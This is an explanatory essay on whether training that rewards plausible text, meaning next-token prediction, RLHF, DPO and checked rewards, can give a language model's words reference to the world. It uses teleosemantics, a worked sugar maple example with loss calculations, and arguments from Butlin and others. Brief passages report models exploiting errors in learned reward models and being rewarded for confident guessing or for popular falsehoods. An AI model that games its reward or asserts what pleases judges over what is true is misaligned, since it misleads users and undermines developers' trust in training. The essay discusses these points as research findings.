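# Whether training that rewards plausible text can make a language model's words refer to the world

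## What it would take for a model's word "maple" to refer to maples

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Developers train it on an enormous body of existing writing and then, usually, on people's judgements of its answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the words it produces stand for anything. Their dispute is a recent one in the theory of meaning, the part of philosophy that asks how sounds, marks on paper or brain states can be about things outside themselves.

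Suppose a model writes "Sugar maples lose their leaves in autumn" and, on another occasion, "Sugar maples are evergreen". Anyone who knows trees would call the second sentence false. It is also unusual, since few documents contain it, but that is a separate fault. If every web page about trees began to repeat it, the sentence would become ordinary text, but sugar maples would still lose their leaves. Whether the sentence is false depends on the trees, not on how often it is written, and it can depend on them only if it is about them. What could make it about them, when the model has processed only text?

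### Content, reference and error

The *representational content* of a sentence, or of a state inside a brain or a machine, is what it is about and how it describes that thing. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, compares having content to drawing a line between the possible ways the world could be that would make the representation true and those that would not. The *correctness condition*, which states where that line falls, is how the world must be for the representation to be accurate. For example, "Sugar maples are evergreen" is accurate if and only if sugar maples keep green leaves all year.

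*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for, as between "maple" and maples. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) speak loosely of a word "hooking onto" something in the world in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The word "Paris" hooks onto the city, and arguably a map of Paris does too. The maple sentence is false partly because of what "sugar maple" refers to. If "sugar maple" were a name for holly, the same string of letters would be true.

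A representation *misrepresents* when it has content that does not fit the world. Having no content at all is a different failing, though people talking about chatbots can easily confuse the two. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) illustrate misrepresentation with "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. For lack of content, they borrow the string "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", which obeys English grammar but means nothing, so no state of the world would make it true or false. A critic who complains that models produce falsehoods has therefore already granted that the models' sentences have content. Someone who holds that the sentences are about nothing can call them false only in the sense that a reader, taking them as English, would come to believe something false.

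The possibility of error is so important to reference that philosophers often use it as a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), for example, a state can be the belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on other days. Any account of how the model's word "maple" refers to maples must therefore also explain how the model can be wrong about them.

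### Sentences, internal states and understanding

Whether the maple sentence has content is a separate question from whether the model understands it. For example, a forestry handbook contains true sentences about maples but has no internal states that represent anything. States in a frog's visual system plausibly represent its prey, though the frog has no sentences. A forester has both sentences and internal states that represent things, and also understands trees.

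One can ask whether a language model's output sentences have content, whether the internal states that lead to them do, and whether the system understands or believes anything. Much of the philosophical literature leaves understanding and belief aside. Williams (2025) asks whether language models rely on representations and, if so, what those represent, and treats this as distinct from whether they understand language or possess concepts. In a later Brains Blog summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. They limit their claims to the internal states and the sentences those states help to cause.

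A model's internal states are also distinct from the sentences it produces. If a state inside the model is about maples and helps produce the word "maple", the sentence can take its content from that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière favour this route. But a sentence could get its content another way even if nothing inside the model were about anything, as the forestry handbook shows. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, therefore argues that theories of what gives words their content are a better guide to a model's output than theories of what gives mental states theirs.

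### The book and the speaker

The handbook and the forester differ in where their content comes from. When the forester says "sugar maples lose their leaves in autumn", her words express what she thinks about maples. Their content is her *own* because she has it through her own states and history. The printed sentence in the handbook has *inherited* content. The press contributed nothing to its meaning, and it is about maples because its author meant maples.

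Lederman and Mahowald call the two cases basic and derivative meaning. A word has derivative meaning when a chain of causes links it back to someone who meant something by it. The name "Shakespeare" on the 13th page of the 423rd copy of a book's third printing refers to the poet because the book's author wrote the name. No human needs to supervise the copying. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied by accident, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare. If wind happened to shape sand into the same letters, a passer-by could read them, but on Lederman and Mahowald's account they would mean nothing, because no such chain links them to anyone who meant something.

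Copying individual words is not enough to make a whole sentence meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a crude model that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word would refer through the same sort of chain as the words in the photocopy, but if they happened to fall into the order "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. The maple sentence can inherit its content only if the process that produced it carries over both the words and whatever combines them into a statement.

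A thinker can have content of its own without first-hand acquaintance with its subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts about uranium are still about uranium. They learned of it from others, but the thoughts are their own. Similarly, the forester may have learned from a book that there are maples in Japan. So a language model's dependence on human writing does not by itself show that whatever content it has is merely inherited.

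However, not all content can be inherited, and Papineau explains why. Suppose an English sentence means what it does because of the thoughts English speakers have when they interpret it. Those thoughts need content too, and if they get it from interpretation by further thoughts, the explanation never ends. So some states must be about things in their own right.

Linking one representation to another inside the same system does not help either. Researchers often discuss the maple problem in terms of "grounding", a word for which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses. One sense is linking a word to a sensory image. But if a machine linked "maple" to a stored picture of a lobed red leaf, we would still have to explain what made it a picture of maples. The sense relevant to reference is what they call referential grounding, which connects a representation to a thing in the world.

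### The frog, the fly and the pellet

*Teleosemantics* is the best-developed attempt to explain how a state gets content without an interpreter. It is a family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function, usually meaning its *selected function*, the effect that explains why selection or learning kept the state. Teleosemantic theorists most often illustrate this with a frog.

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded signals from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while they moved objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded vigorously to small objects but not to the straight edge of a dark object, however it moved. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They fired when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across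 the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. This fits the frog's behaviour, since a frog will starve among motionless insects but leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect.

The frog has a state, a burst of firing in certain fibres, that tends to occur when a fly passes. This state *carries information* about flies, meaning that flies cause it or that it reliably occurs together with them. Is a state simply about whatever it correlates with?

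Correlation alone could not make a model's word "maple" refer to maples, for two reasons. Every effect carries information about its cause, so if that were enough for content, smoke would represent fire and the world would be full of representations that explain nothing. Worse, a theory built on correlation leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the crude view that a state represents whatever causes it, Joan's state must mean "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Every apparent error becomes a correct representation of something broader. Similarly, if something inside a language model responded to passages about maples and occasionally to passages about plane trees, its content on the crude view would be "maple or plane tree", and responding to a passage about plane trees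 could never be a mistake.

Papineau's discussion of vervet monkeys counts against the obvious fix, which is to let a state represent its *usual* cause and to count the rare ones as errors. Vervets have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose (Papineau does not claim this) that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes cause most eagle calls. If the call represented its usual cause, it would mean something like "cloud". But the call is useful only on the few occasions when there is an eagle, because looking up at a cloud does not help a monkey.

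Ancestral frogs whose fibres fired at passing flies caught more of them and left more offspring, which is part of why frogs today have such fibres. This history of selection gives the firing a function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that is not their function, because the noise does not explain why there are hearts. A thing can also have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin when it no longer can.

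Now error has a place. When a fly passes and the fibres fire, the state does what selection kept it for, and it represents correctly. An experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, as in the case that Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, discusses, and the fibres fire in just the same way. The frog swallows the pellet. Its state has failed in its function, and so it has misrepresented a pellet as prey. (Theorists dispute whether the state is about flies, food or any small, dark, moving thing, and on the last of these readings the pellet is no mistake.)

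Papineau states one version of the idea as a general recipe. If a system responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*, and the purpose of the response is to achieve some end *E*, then the content of *R* is the condition *C* that ensures that *B* leads to *E*. For the frog, *R* is the firing, *B* is the snap of the tongue and *E* is a meal, so *C* is that food is within reach. The recipe applies as long as something acts on the firing, even if no one interprets it.

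On this theory, how often a state succeeds does not determine its function, as the cautious monkeys show, so a model that was frequently wrong about maples might still have states about maples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several of the theory's leading defenders allow that learning within a single lifetime can also give states their functions, so selection need not take millions of years. Some critics of this historical notion of function prefer to define a part's function by what it currently contributes to the workings of the whole. Defenders reply that only a history of selection can explain malfunction, which the theory needs to account for error.

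### Where the maples drop out

Training a language model is at least something like selection by learning. In *pre-training*, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in existing text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. In *preference training*, people judge which of two answers is better, and further adjustments make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Both stages favour *plausible text*, meaning text that is probable given the training corpus or that a human judge would approve of, whether or not it is true.

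When the model completes "Sugar maples lose their leaves in", the training procedure compares its prediction with the next word of a document, not with any maple. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly misses a meal, but a model that predicts "evergreen" where a mistaken author wrote "evergreen" is reinforced just as it would be for a true word. If a state is about what it was selected for, the model's states seem to be about words, or about what pleases its judges.

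On the other hand, people who had looked at maples wrote many of the documents, and the patterns in their writing reflect what maples are like. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model's states can carry information about the world at second hand, and they regard this as the easy part of the case. The model would also need a *world-involving function*, one whose success depends on how things outside language are, and it is harder to explain how training for plausible text could supply it.

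Some philosophers doubt that training that rewards plausible text can make a model's words refer to the world. Butlin argued in 2021, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* recounts, that predicting words is a task wholly within language. A sceptic may add that preference training only replaces text with human opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière maintain that training can select internal states because they track the world, since tracking it can help a model produce the text that training rewards. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that "maple" may refer to maples in a model's output because the word came from people whose use of it traces back to the trees. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, hold that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that a language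 model cannot plausibly have those intentions.

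## What next-token prediction and human feedback reward

These positions differ partly over what training selects for. Developers specify this exactly, using a formula at each stage to score the model's output. No term in these formulas stands for maples or for truth, but a formula can still favour true sentences if one of its inputs, such as a text or a judge's verdict, depends on the facts.

### The loss on the next token

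Pre-training scores each of the model's predictions with a *loss*, a number that training tries to make small. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability $q$ that the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document:

$$\text{loss} = -\log q(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{preceding text})$$

The loss is 0 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. These values are in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Pre-training minimises the average of this loss over the whole corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) states the same objective for whole documents. The two versions agree because the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

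Suppose that exactly 100 texts in a corpus contain the words "Sugar maples are". In 70 of them the next word is "evergreen", which is false, and in 30 it is "deciduous", the word for trees that lose their leaves each year. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token. If nothing else in the texts tells them apart, the model has to give the same probabilities in all 100 cases. Here is how four possible predictions score:

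| Probability of "evergreen" | Probability of "deciduous" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.64 |

The model that copies the proportions in the corpus, 30 true texts to 70 false ones, scores best. The model that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 scores worst, because it loses only 0.11 nats on each true text but 2.30 on each false one. Exaggerating the share of false texts also worsens the score, but by less.

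This holds for any corpus. Write $p$ for the proportions in the corpus and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The first part depends only on the corpus. It is 0.61 nats in the maple case, and no model's loss can be lower. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative (Gibbs' inequality) and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the model that favours the truth, it is 1.03 nats, the difference between 1.64 and 0.61. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the corpus, whether or not the corpus's sentences are true. If sugar maples were evergreen and the 100 texts stayed as they are, every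 number in the table would be the same.

Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error in *base models*, which have had only pre-training. Large corpora contain many factual errors, and base models may repeat them.

The model should match a *conditional* distribution, though, one that depends on the preceding text. Suppose 20 of the 100 texts are forestry handbooks, recognisable from their style, and 18 of those 20 have "deciduous". Of the other 80 texts, 12 do. A model that can recognise a handbook does best to give the true word, "deciduous", a probability of 0.9 in handbooks and 0.15 elsewhere, which lowers the average loss from 0.61 to 0.40 nats. So the loss rewards a model for distinguishing reliable kinds of text from unreliable ones. However, it does so only because the kinds of text differ in their wording, and it equally rewards the model for predicting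 "evergreen" in the other 80 texts.

The formula describes what pre-training rewards, but it doesn't fully describe what the resulting model does. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training objective that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot have more sophisticated abilities. A model trained only on prediction may, for example, learn to translate between languages.

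### From judgements to a reward

A base model that called sugar maples evergreen in 70% of its answers would mislead people about trees. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but do not want it to assert that misconception half of the time. Training on text prediction does not separate being aware of a misconception from asserting it, so developers train the model further on what people prefer.

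The classic method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, each output a model produces receives a number, the *reward*, and training makes outputs with a high reward more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

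The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with no human judging the answers at this stage.

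To turn comparisons into numbers, researchers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two scores determines how often judges prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big)}$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss is again a negative log probability, but of a person's choice between two answers instead of the next word in a document.

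Suppose someone asks whether sugar maples keep their leaves in winter, and judges compare two answers, "Yes, they are evergreen" and "No, they are deciduous". The judges go by what sounds familiar and prefer the false answer 65% of the time. The scores that best fit these judgements are higher for the false answer by $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. Only the difference matters, since adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. The scores would be the same if the judges had made the same choices for another reason, such as the false answer being shorter.

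Judges do not need to agree for this to work. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one labeller. The reward models were also imperfect. In one experiment, they predicted the preferences of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

### Reward minus a penalty

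Training that pursued the reward alone could drive the model towards strange answers that happen to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the earlier model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the fine-tuned model this stage started from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and $\pi$'s answers. The second term is the KL divergence again, weighted by $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps the answers varied, since the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring one.

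The objective has an exact solution. The best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's earlier probability by exp(reward/β), then divides the results by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1.

Rafailov and colleagues derive this by first dividing the objective by $-\beta$, so that the task becomes minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward term can move inside the logarithm, which gives $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta))\big)$. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it the probability distribution $\pi^*$ and leaves a separate term that does not depend on $\pi$. The rest is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. By Gibbs' inequality, it is smallest when the two are equal, the same reasoning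 used to identify the best next-token predictor.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.5$ in the maple question and that the reference model still gives the false answer a probability of 0.70 and the true one 0.30. Suppose also that the true answer scores 0 and the false one 0.62. The false answer's weight is then 0.70 × exp(0.62/0.5), or about 2.41, and the true answer's weight stays at 0.30. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of about 0.89 for the false answer and 0.11 for the true one.

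The trained model thus gives the false answer more often than it appeared in the corpus (70%) and more often than the judges preferred it (65%). The formula raises the judges' odds in favour of the falsehood, 65 to 35, to the power 1/β, here 2, and multiplies the result by the reference model's odds, 7 to 3.

A smaller $\beta$ gives the judges more influence. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default, at which the falsehood would rise above 0.999. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, while *WildTrace* (2026) used a value of 5, at which the falsehood would rise only from 0.70 to 0.73. (The three training set-ups differ in other ways, so their values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable.)

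*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $\pi^*$ the other way round, to express the reward through the model that it would produce:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. One can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores. For each pair, with $y_w$ as the answer that the judge preferred and $y_l$ as the one the judge rejected, the loss is

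$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training on this loss makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and it makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

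In the maple case, the DPO loss is lowest when the expression in brackets equals 0.62 for the false answer over the true one, since $\sigma(0.62)$ is 0.65. The model then gives the false answer a probability of 0.89, the same result as before. Like the other formulas, this describes an ideal end point, and real training on a limited set of comparisons only approaches it.

### A judge who looks it up

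Suppose everything stays the same except that the judges consult a forestry handbook before they choose, and prefer the true answer 90% of the time. The scores then differ by $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.20, in favour of the truth. With $\beta = 0.5$, multiplying the true answer's probability of 0.30 by 81 and rescaling gives about 0.97.

The formula, the value of $\beta$ and the reference model are the same in both cases, but the final probability of the true answer is 0.11 in one and 0.97 in the other. If the judges chose at random, it would stay at 0.30. To make the two answers equally likely, the judges would have to prefer the true one about 60% of the time, because the model learned from the corpus to favor the false one.

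The reward was the judges' approval in both cases, so all of this is consistent with the view that preference training only rewards what people like. But the careful judges' approval depends on the handbook, which in turn depends on people having looked at trees.

### How developers train models now

Current training has more stages than InstructGPT's, and human judges directly supply less of the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused much of the procedure, the work after pre-training begins with fine-tuning on 2.1 million examples, followed by DPO on 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Olmo 3's procedure also includes reinforcement learning on "verifiable rewards". *WildTrace* applied the three methods to Olmo 3 models in that order.

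A verifiable reward is a *checked reward*, one that depends on a test of the answer rather than on a judge's impression of it. For example, if the task is to write a program that sorts a list, the training procedure runs the program on test lists and gives a reward of 1 if every list comes out sorted and 0 otherwise, however elegant the program looks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. *DéjàQ* (2026) likewise writes the objective as a reward, either 0 or 1, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, so the exact solution above applies here too. If a check gave a reward of 1 for "deciduous" and 0 for "evergreen", then with $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of "deciduous", the true answer, would rise from 0.30 to 0.76. This is lower than the 0.97 that the careful judges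 produced, because the two rewards differ by only 1 here, compared with 2.20 there. With $\beta = 0.1$ the probability would rise above 0.999.

Developers use checked rewards mainly for tasks that a computer can check. *K2-Think* (2025) reports training a model on nearly 92,000 such tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), developers now use human preferences mainly for open-ended conversation, where there is often no single correct answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a learned reward model is only an approximation and the language model can exploit its errors.

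Even when people's preferences supply the reward, those people may have little direct involvement in the training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses an existing open reward model to score its language model's answers to open-ended prompts and collects no new human labels. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another source of reward, the *rubric*, which is a list of written criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the training procedure combines the results into one number.

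### Where truth can enter

Under these formulas, facts about maples can affect what training rewards in four ways: through the corpus, the judge's knowledge, the judge's instructions, or a reward based on checking the answer.

The corpus is accurate to the extent that its writers were right. Developers can improve it by choosing which texts to include. If they removed 60 of the 70 false texts about maples, the best prediction would give the truth a probability of 0.75, with no change to the loss function. The answers that labellers write for fine-tuning work the same way, since they are more text for the model to predict.

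However, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model trained on a corpus without errors would still produce some false statements. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can learn that a date belongs in the sentence without learning which date. The fact that sugar maples are deciduous is different, because many texts repeat it and it fits with much else about the trees. The year someone planted a particular maple in a village square is more like a birthday.

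A judge's knowledge matters because the judge has to recognise the true answer to prefer it. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labellers to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, which keeps some uninformed verdicts out of the data. When a reward model replaces the judge, the judge's knowledge reaches the language model only through past comparisons. If nobody compared two answers about maples, the reward model extrapolates its score for "evergreen" from verdicts on other subjects.

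Two labellers who know the same facts can still prefer different answers if their instructions differ. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness while collecting training data, but reversed the order for their final evaluations. Under the training instructions, a labeller who knew that sugar maples are deciduous could prefer a clear, well-organised answer that got this wrong over a rambling one that didn't.

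Instructions can also contain facts. The guidelines for the final evaluations warn labellers against outputs that claim Hillary Clinton served time in prison. If a user asks why she went to jail, the answer must reject the premise. Rubrics include facts more systematically. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the prompt for generating a rubric includes a reference answer as guidance and an instruction to mark the critical facts "essential". A rubric for the maple question could then require the answer to state that the trees lose their leaves, and a judge could apply it without knowing anything about trees.

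A checked reward bypasses the judge's impression of the answer, but what it guarantees depends on the check. Running a program against tests shows whether it passes them. For facts about the world, the check usually compares the model's answer with one that someone has already written down. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) trains models in fields that include agriculture, and gives a fixed reward if the model's answer equals the reference answer. It also rewards good reasoning, but only when the final answer matches. If the reference answer to the maple question were mistakenly "evergreen", training with a reward of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the probability of that false answer from 0.70 to about 0.95.

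Grading answers against a correct reference can still reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about when someone planted the maple in the square. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about the benchmarks developers use to compare models, and the same arithmetic applies to a training reward of that form. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the deduction is 1 point, so the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

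## The case that such training yields content about text or opinion, not about the world

None of the formulas for pre-training or preference training has a term for maples, and some philosophers conclude that nothing in the resulting model is about maples either. Most of them don't think that the model's states are about nothing. They think the states are about text, or about what people approve of. The reasoning joins teleosemantics to a description of training:

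1. What a state is about depends on what selection kept it for.
2. Pre-training keeps states that help the model's predictions fit existing text.
3. Preference training keeps states that help its answers fit the opinions of the people who judge them.
4. A state can fit the text, or the judges' opinions, without fitting the trees.
5. So neither stage keeps a state for fitting the trees.
6. So the model's states are about text or opinion, and not about maples.

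Papineau's account of content seems to imply directly that such training yields content about text or opinion. On his account, a state's content is the condition that ensures that the behaviour it prompts achieves its end. For example, a state might make "evergreen" more probable after "Sugar maples are". In pre-training the end is a low loss, which is ensured if the next word in the document is "evergreen", so the state is about the next word. In preference training the end is a high reward, which is ensured if judges prefer the answer, so the state is about what judges prefer. Neither condition includes whether sugar maples keep their leaves in winter.

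Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the step from 4 to 5, because a state may come to fit the text by tracking the trees. Williams thinks that the models may represent things in the world despite their "text-boundedness", or confinement to text.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, published the best-known sceptical example in 2020. It predates this argument and differs from it. As Reynolds (2026) recounts it in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, two people stranded on separate islands communicate by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable but cannot observe either island. It learns to predict their messages, then tries to impersonate one of them. Bender and Koller argue that its replies remain disconnected from what the two people discuss, because it has access only to linguistic *form*, the signals themselves.

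Suppose a maple grows on one of the islands and its owner often writes about it. The octopus could learn to continue "The maple has turned" with "red". If a storm brought the tree down, the octopus would keep producing remarks about its colour until the messages changed.

The example concerns what the octopus can observe, whereas the numbered argument concerns what training rewards, and either can change without the other. If the octopus had a periscope but kept only the habits that improved its predictions of the messages, it would see the maple, yet by the numbered argument its states would still be about messages. Suppose instead that it has no periscope, but the islander follows its advice on when to tap the tree for sap and keeps writing to it only if the sap runs. The tree then affects which of the octopus's habits survive, although the octopus has only ever encountered signals.

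So the octopus example illustrates how a system could predict messages well with no contact with the islands, but it gives no reason to think that a system confined to text could never be rewarded for describing the islands correctly.

### Butlin's two kinds of machine

The philosopher Patrick Butlin bases his account on this difference between what a system receives and what it is for. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), he asks whether a machine could have the concepts it would need to understand human language. To understand "I have a rash", for example, it would need a concept that refers to rashes. He concludes that language models such as GPT-3 could not have such concepts but that chatbots might, even though both receive and produce only text.

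His argument starts from the function of the whole system. The function of a descriptive representation is to convey or store information about some state of affairs. The sentence "My skin is red" can do that only when the speaker's skin is red, which is why that is its truth condition. A designed or evolved system contains such representations because they help it perform its own function. So if we know the system's function, we can work out what information it needs, and from that what its representations are probably about.

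Butlin's main example is a medical chatbot that questions a patient, reaches a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do. To succeed, it would probably have to build a record of the patient's symptoms, and part of that record might mean that there is a red patch of skin on the patient's calf. If the record were wrong, the diagnosis would tend to be wrong too. GPT-3's task, by contrast, is to continue a text in a probable way, which requires information about which words have appeared and which are likely to follow. It may therefore represent the word "skin" without representing skin itself.

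One objection is that GPT-3 gets many facts right, answering 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test correctly without any supporting text. Butlin replies that likely sequences of words are correlated with facts. If GPT-3 can name the king of England before John, it may represent that John succeeded Richard I, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He favours the second explanation, partly because he expects GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions.

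Repeating a common misconception is weaker evidence for Butlin's view than it looks, because people who believe the misconception repeat it too, and their belief is still about the world. Better evidence would be a model that calls sugar maples "evergreen" after text that reads like a web forum and "deciduous" after text that reads like a forestry handbook, as the training loss rewards it for doing. Someone with a single opinion about sugar maples wouldn't switch like that unless she was imitating the two kinds of writer.

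Butlin also answers the objection that people use GPT-3 for tasks that concern the world, such as answering medical questions. He argues that only an artefact's *proper function*, the intended performance that guided its making or modification, fixes its content. An *expedient function* is a use that had no influence on the artefact's form, such as opening paint tins with a screwdriver. GPT-3's developers trained it solely on linguistic tasks, so on this account answering medical questions is an expedient function and doesn't fix content.

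In the rest of the paper, Butlin explains how a chatbot with no skin could mean by "rash" what people mean by it. Butlin relies on *social externalism*, the view that what someone's concept refers to depends partly on what the associated word means in their community. Even someone with a sketchy idea of viruses can think about them if they accept correction from people who know more. Butlin imagines a chatbot that applies "tattoo" to a marker-pen stain and changes its usage when the patient corrects it. A chatbot could also have a symbol that becomes active when patients report headaches, and so tends to be active when they have headaches. Similarly, a person may rely on a friend who recognises a curlew's call to tell when one is near.

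By the same reasoning, a chatbot that diagnosed diseased trees from foresters' typed descriptions could have a concept of maples. Butlin accepts that a chatbot could not have any concepts that require experience, as people often think the concept of pain does. But he points out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English.

On Butlin's account, using the community's words isn't enough for GPT-3 to share its concept of maples. A system can share that concept only if it already uses representations of things outside language, and GPT-3's task doesn't require any. The argument therefore depends on the claim that this task is purely linguistic.

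That claim fits a base model, but it's less clear that it fits current assistants. Butlin wrote before ChatGPT and treated the chatbot as a product that someone might build for a particular purpose. Developers now make chatbots by training language models further, and their intentions guide that training. OpenAI's instructions to the InstructGPT labellers covered truthfulness as well as helpfulness. By Butlin's test, the resulting model may have a proper function that concerns the world.

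### Word statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the sceptical conclusion to models that have had this further training. It notes that people who think language models represent the world often appeal to teleosemantics, and argues that current models have serious trouble meeting that theory's requirement about selection history.

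The paper's claims are about *activation vectors*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, and *features*, which are roughly patterns in those numbers that go with a recognisable property. According to the paper, these represent *co-occurrence statistics* in a pre-trained model, meaning facts about which words appear together and how often. Fine-tuning then shifts them towards representing human beliefs.

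This changes what counts as a mistake. Return to the invented case in which 70 of 100 texts call sugar maples evergreen and 65% of judges' choices favour that answer. Suppose that some state in the model leads it to write "Sugar maples are evergreen":

| What the state represents | When it is correct | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Which word usually follows | "Evergreen" follows "Sugar maples are" in most texts | Correct |
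| What people believe | Most people take sugar maples to be evergreen | Correct, if the judges' choices reflect what people believe |
| The trees | Sugar maples keep green leaves all year | Incorrect |

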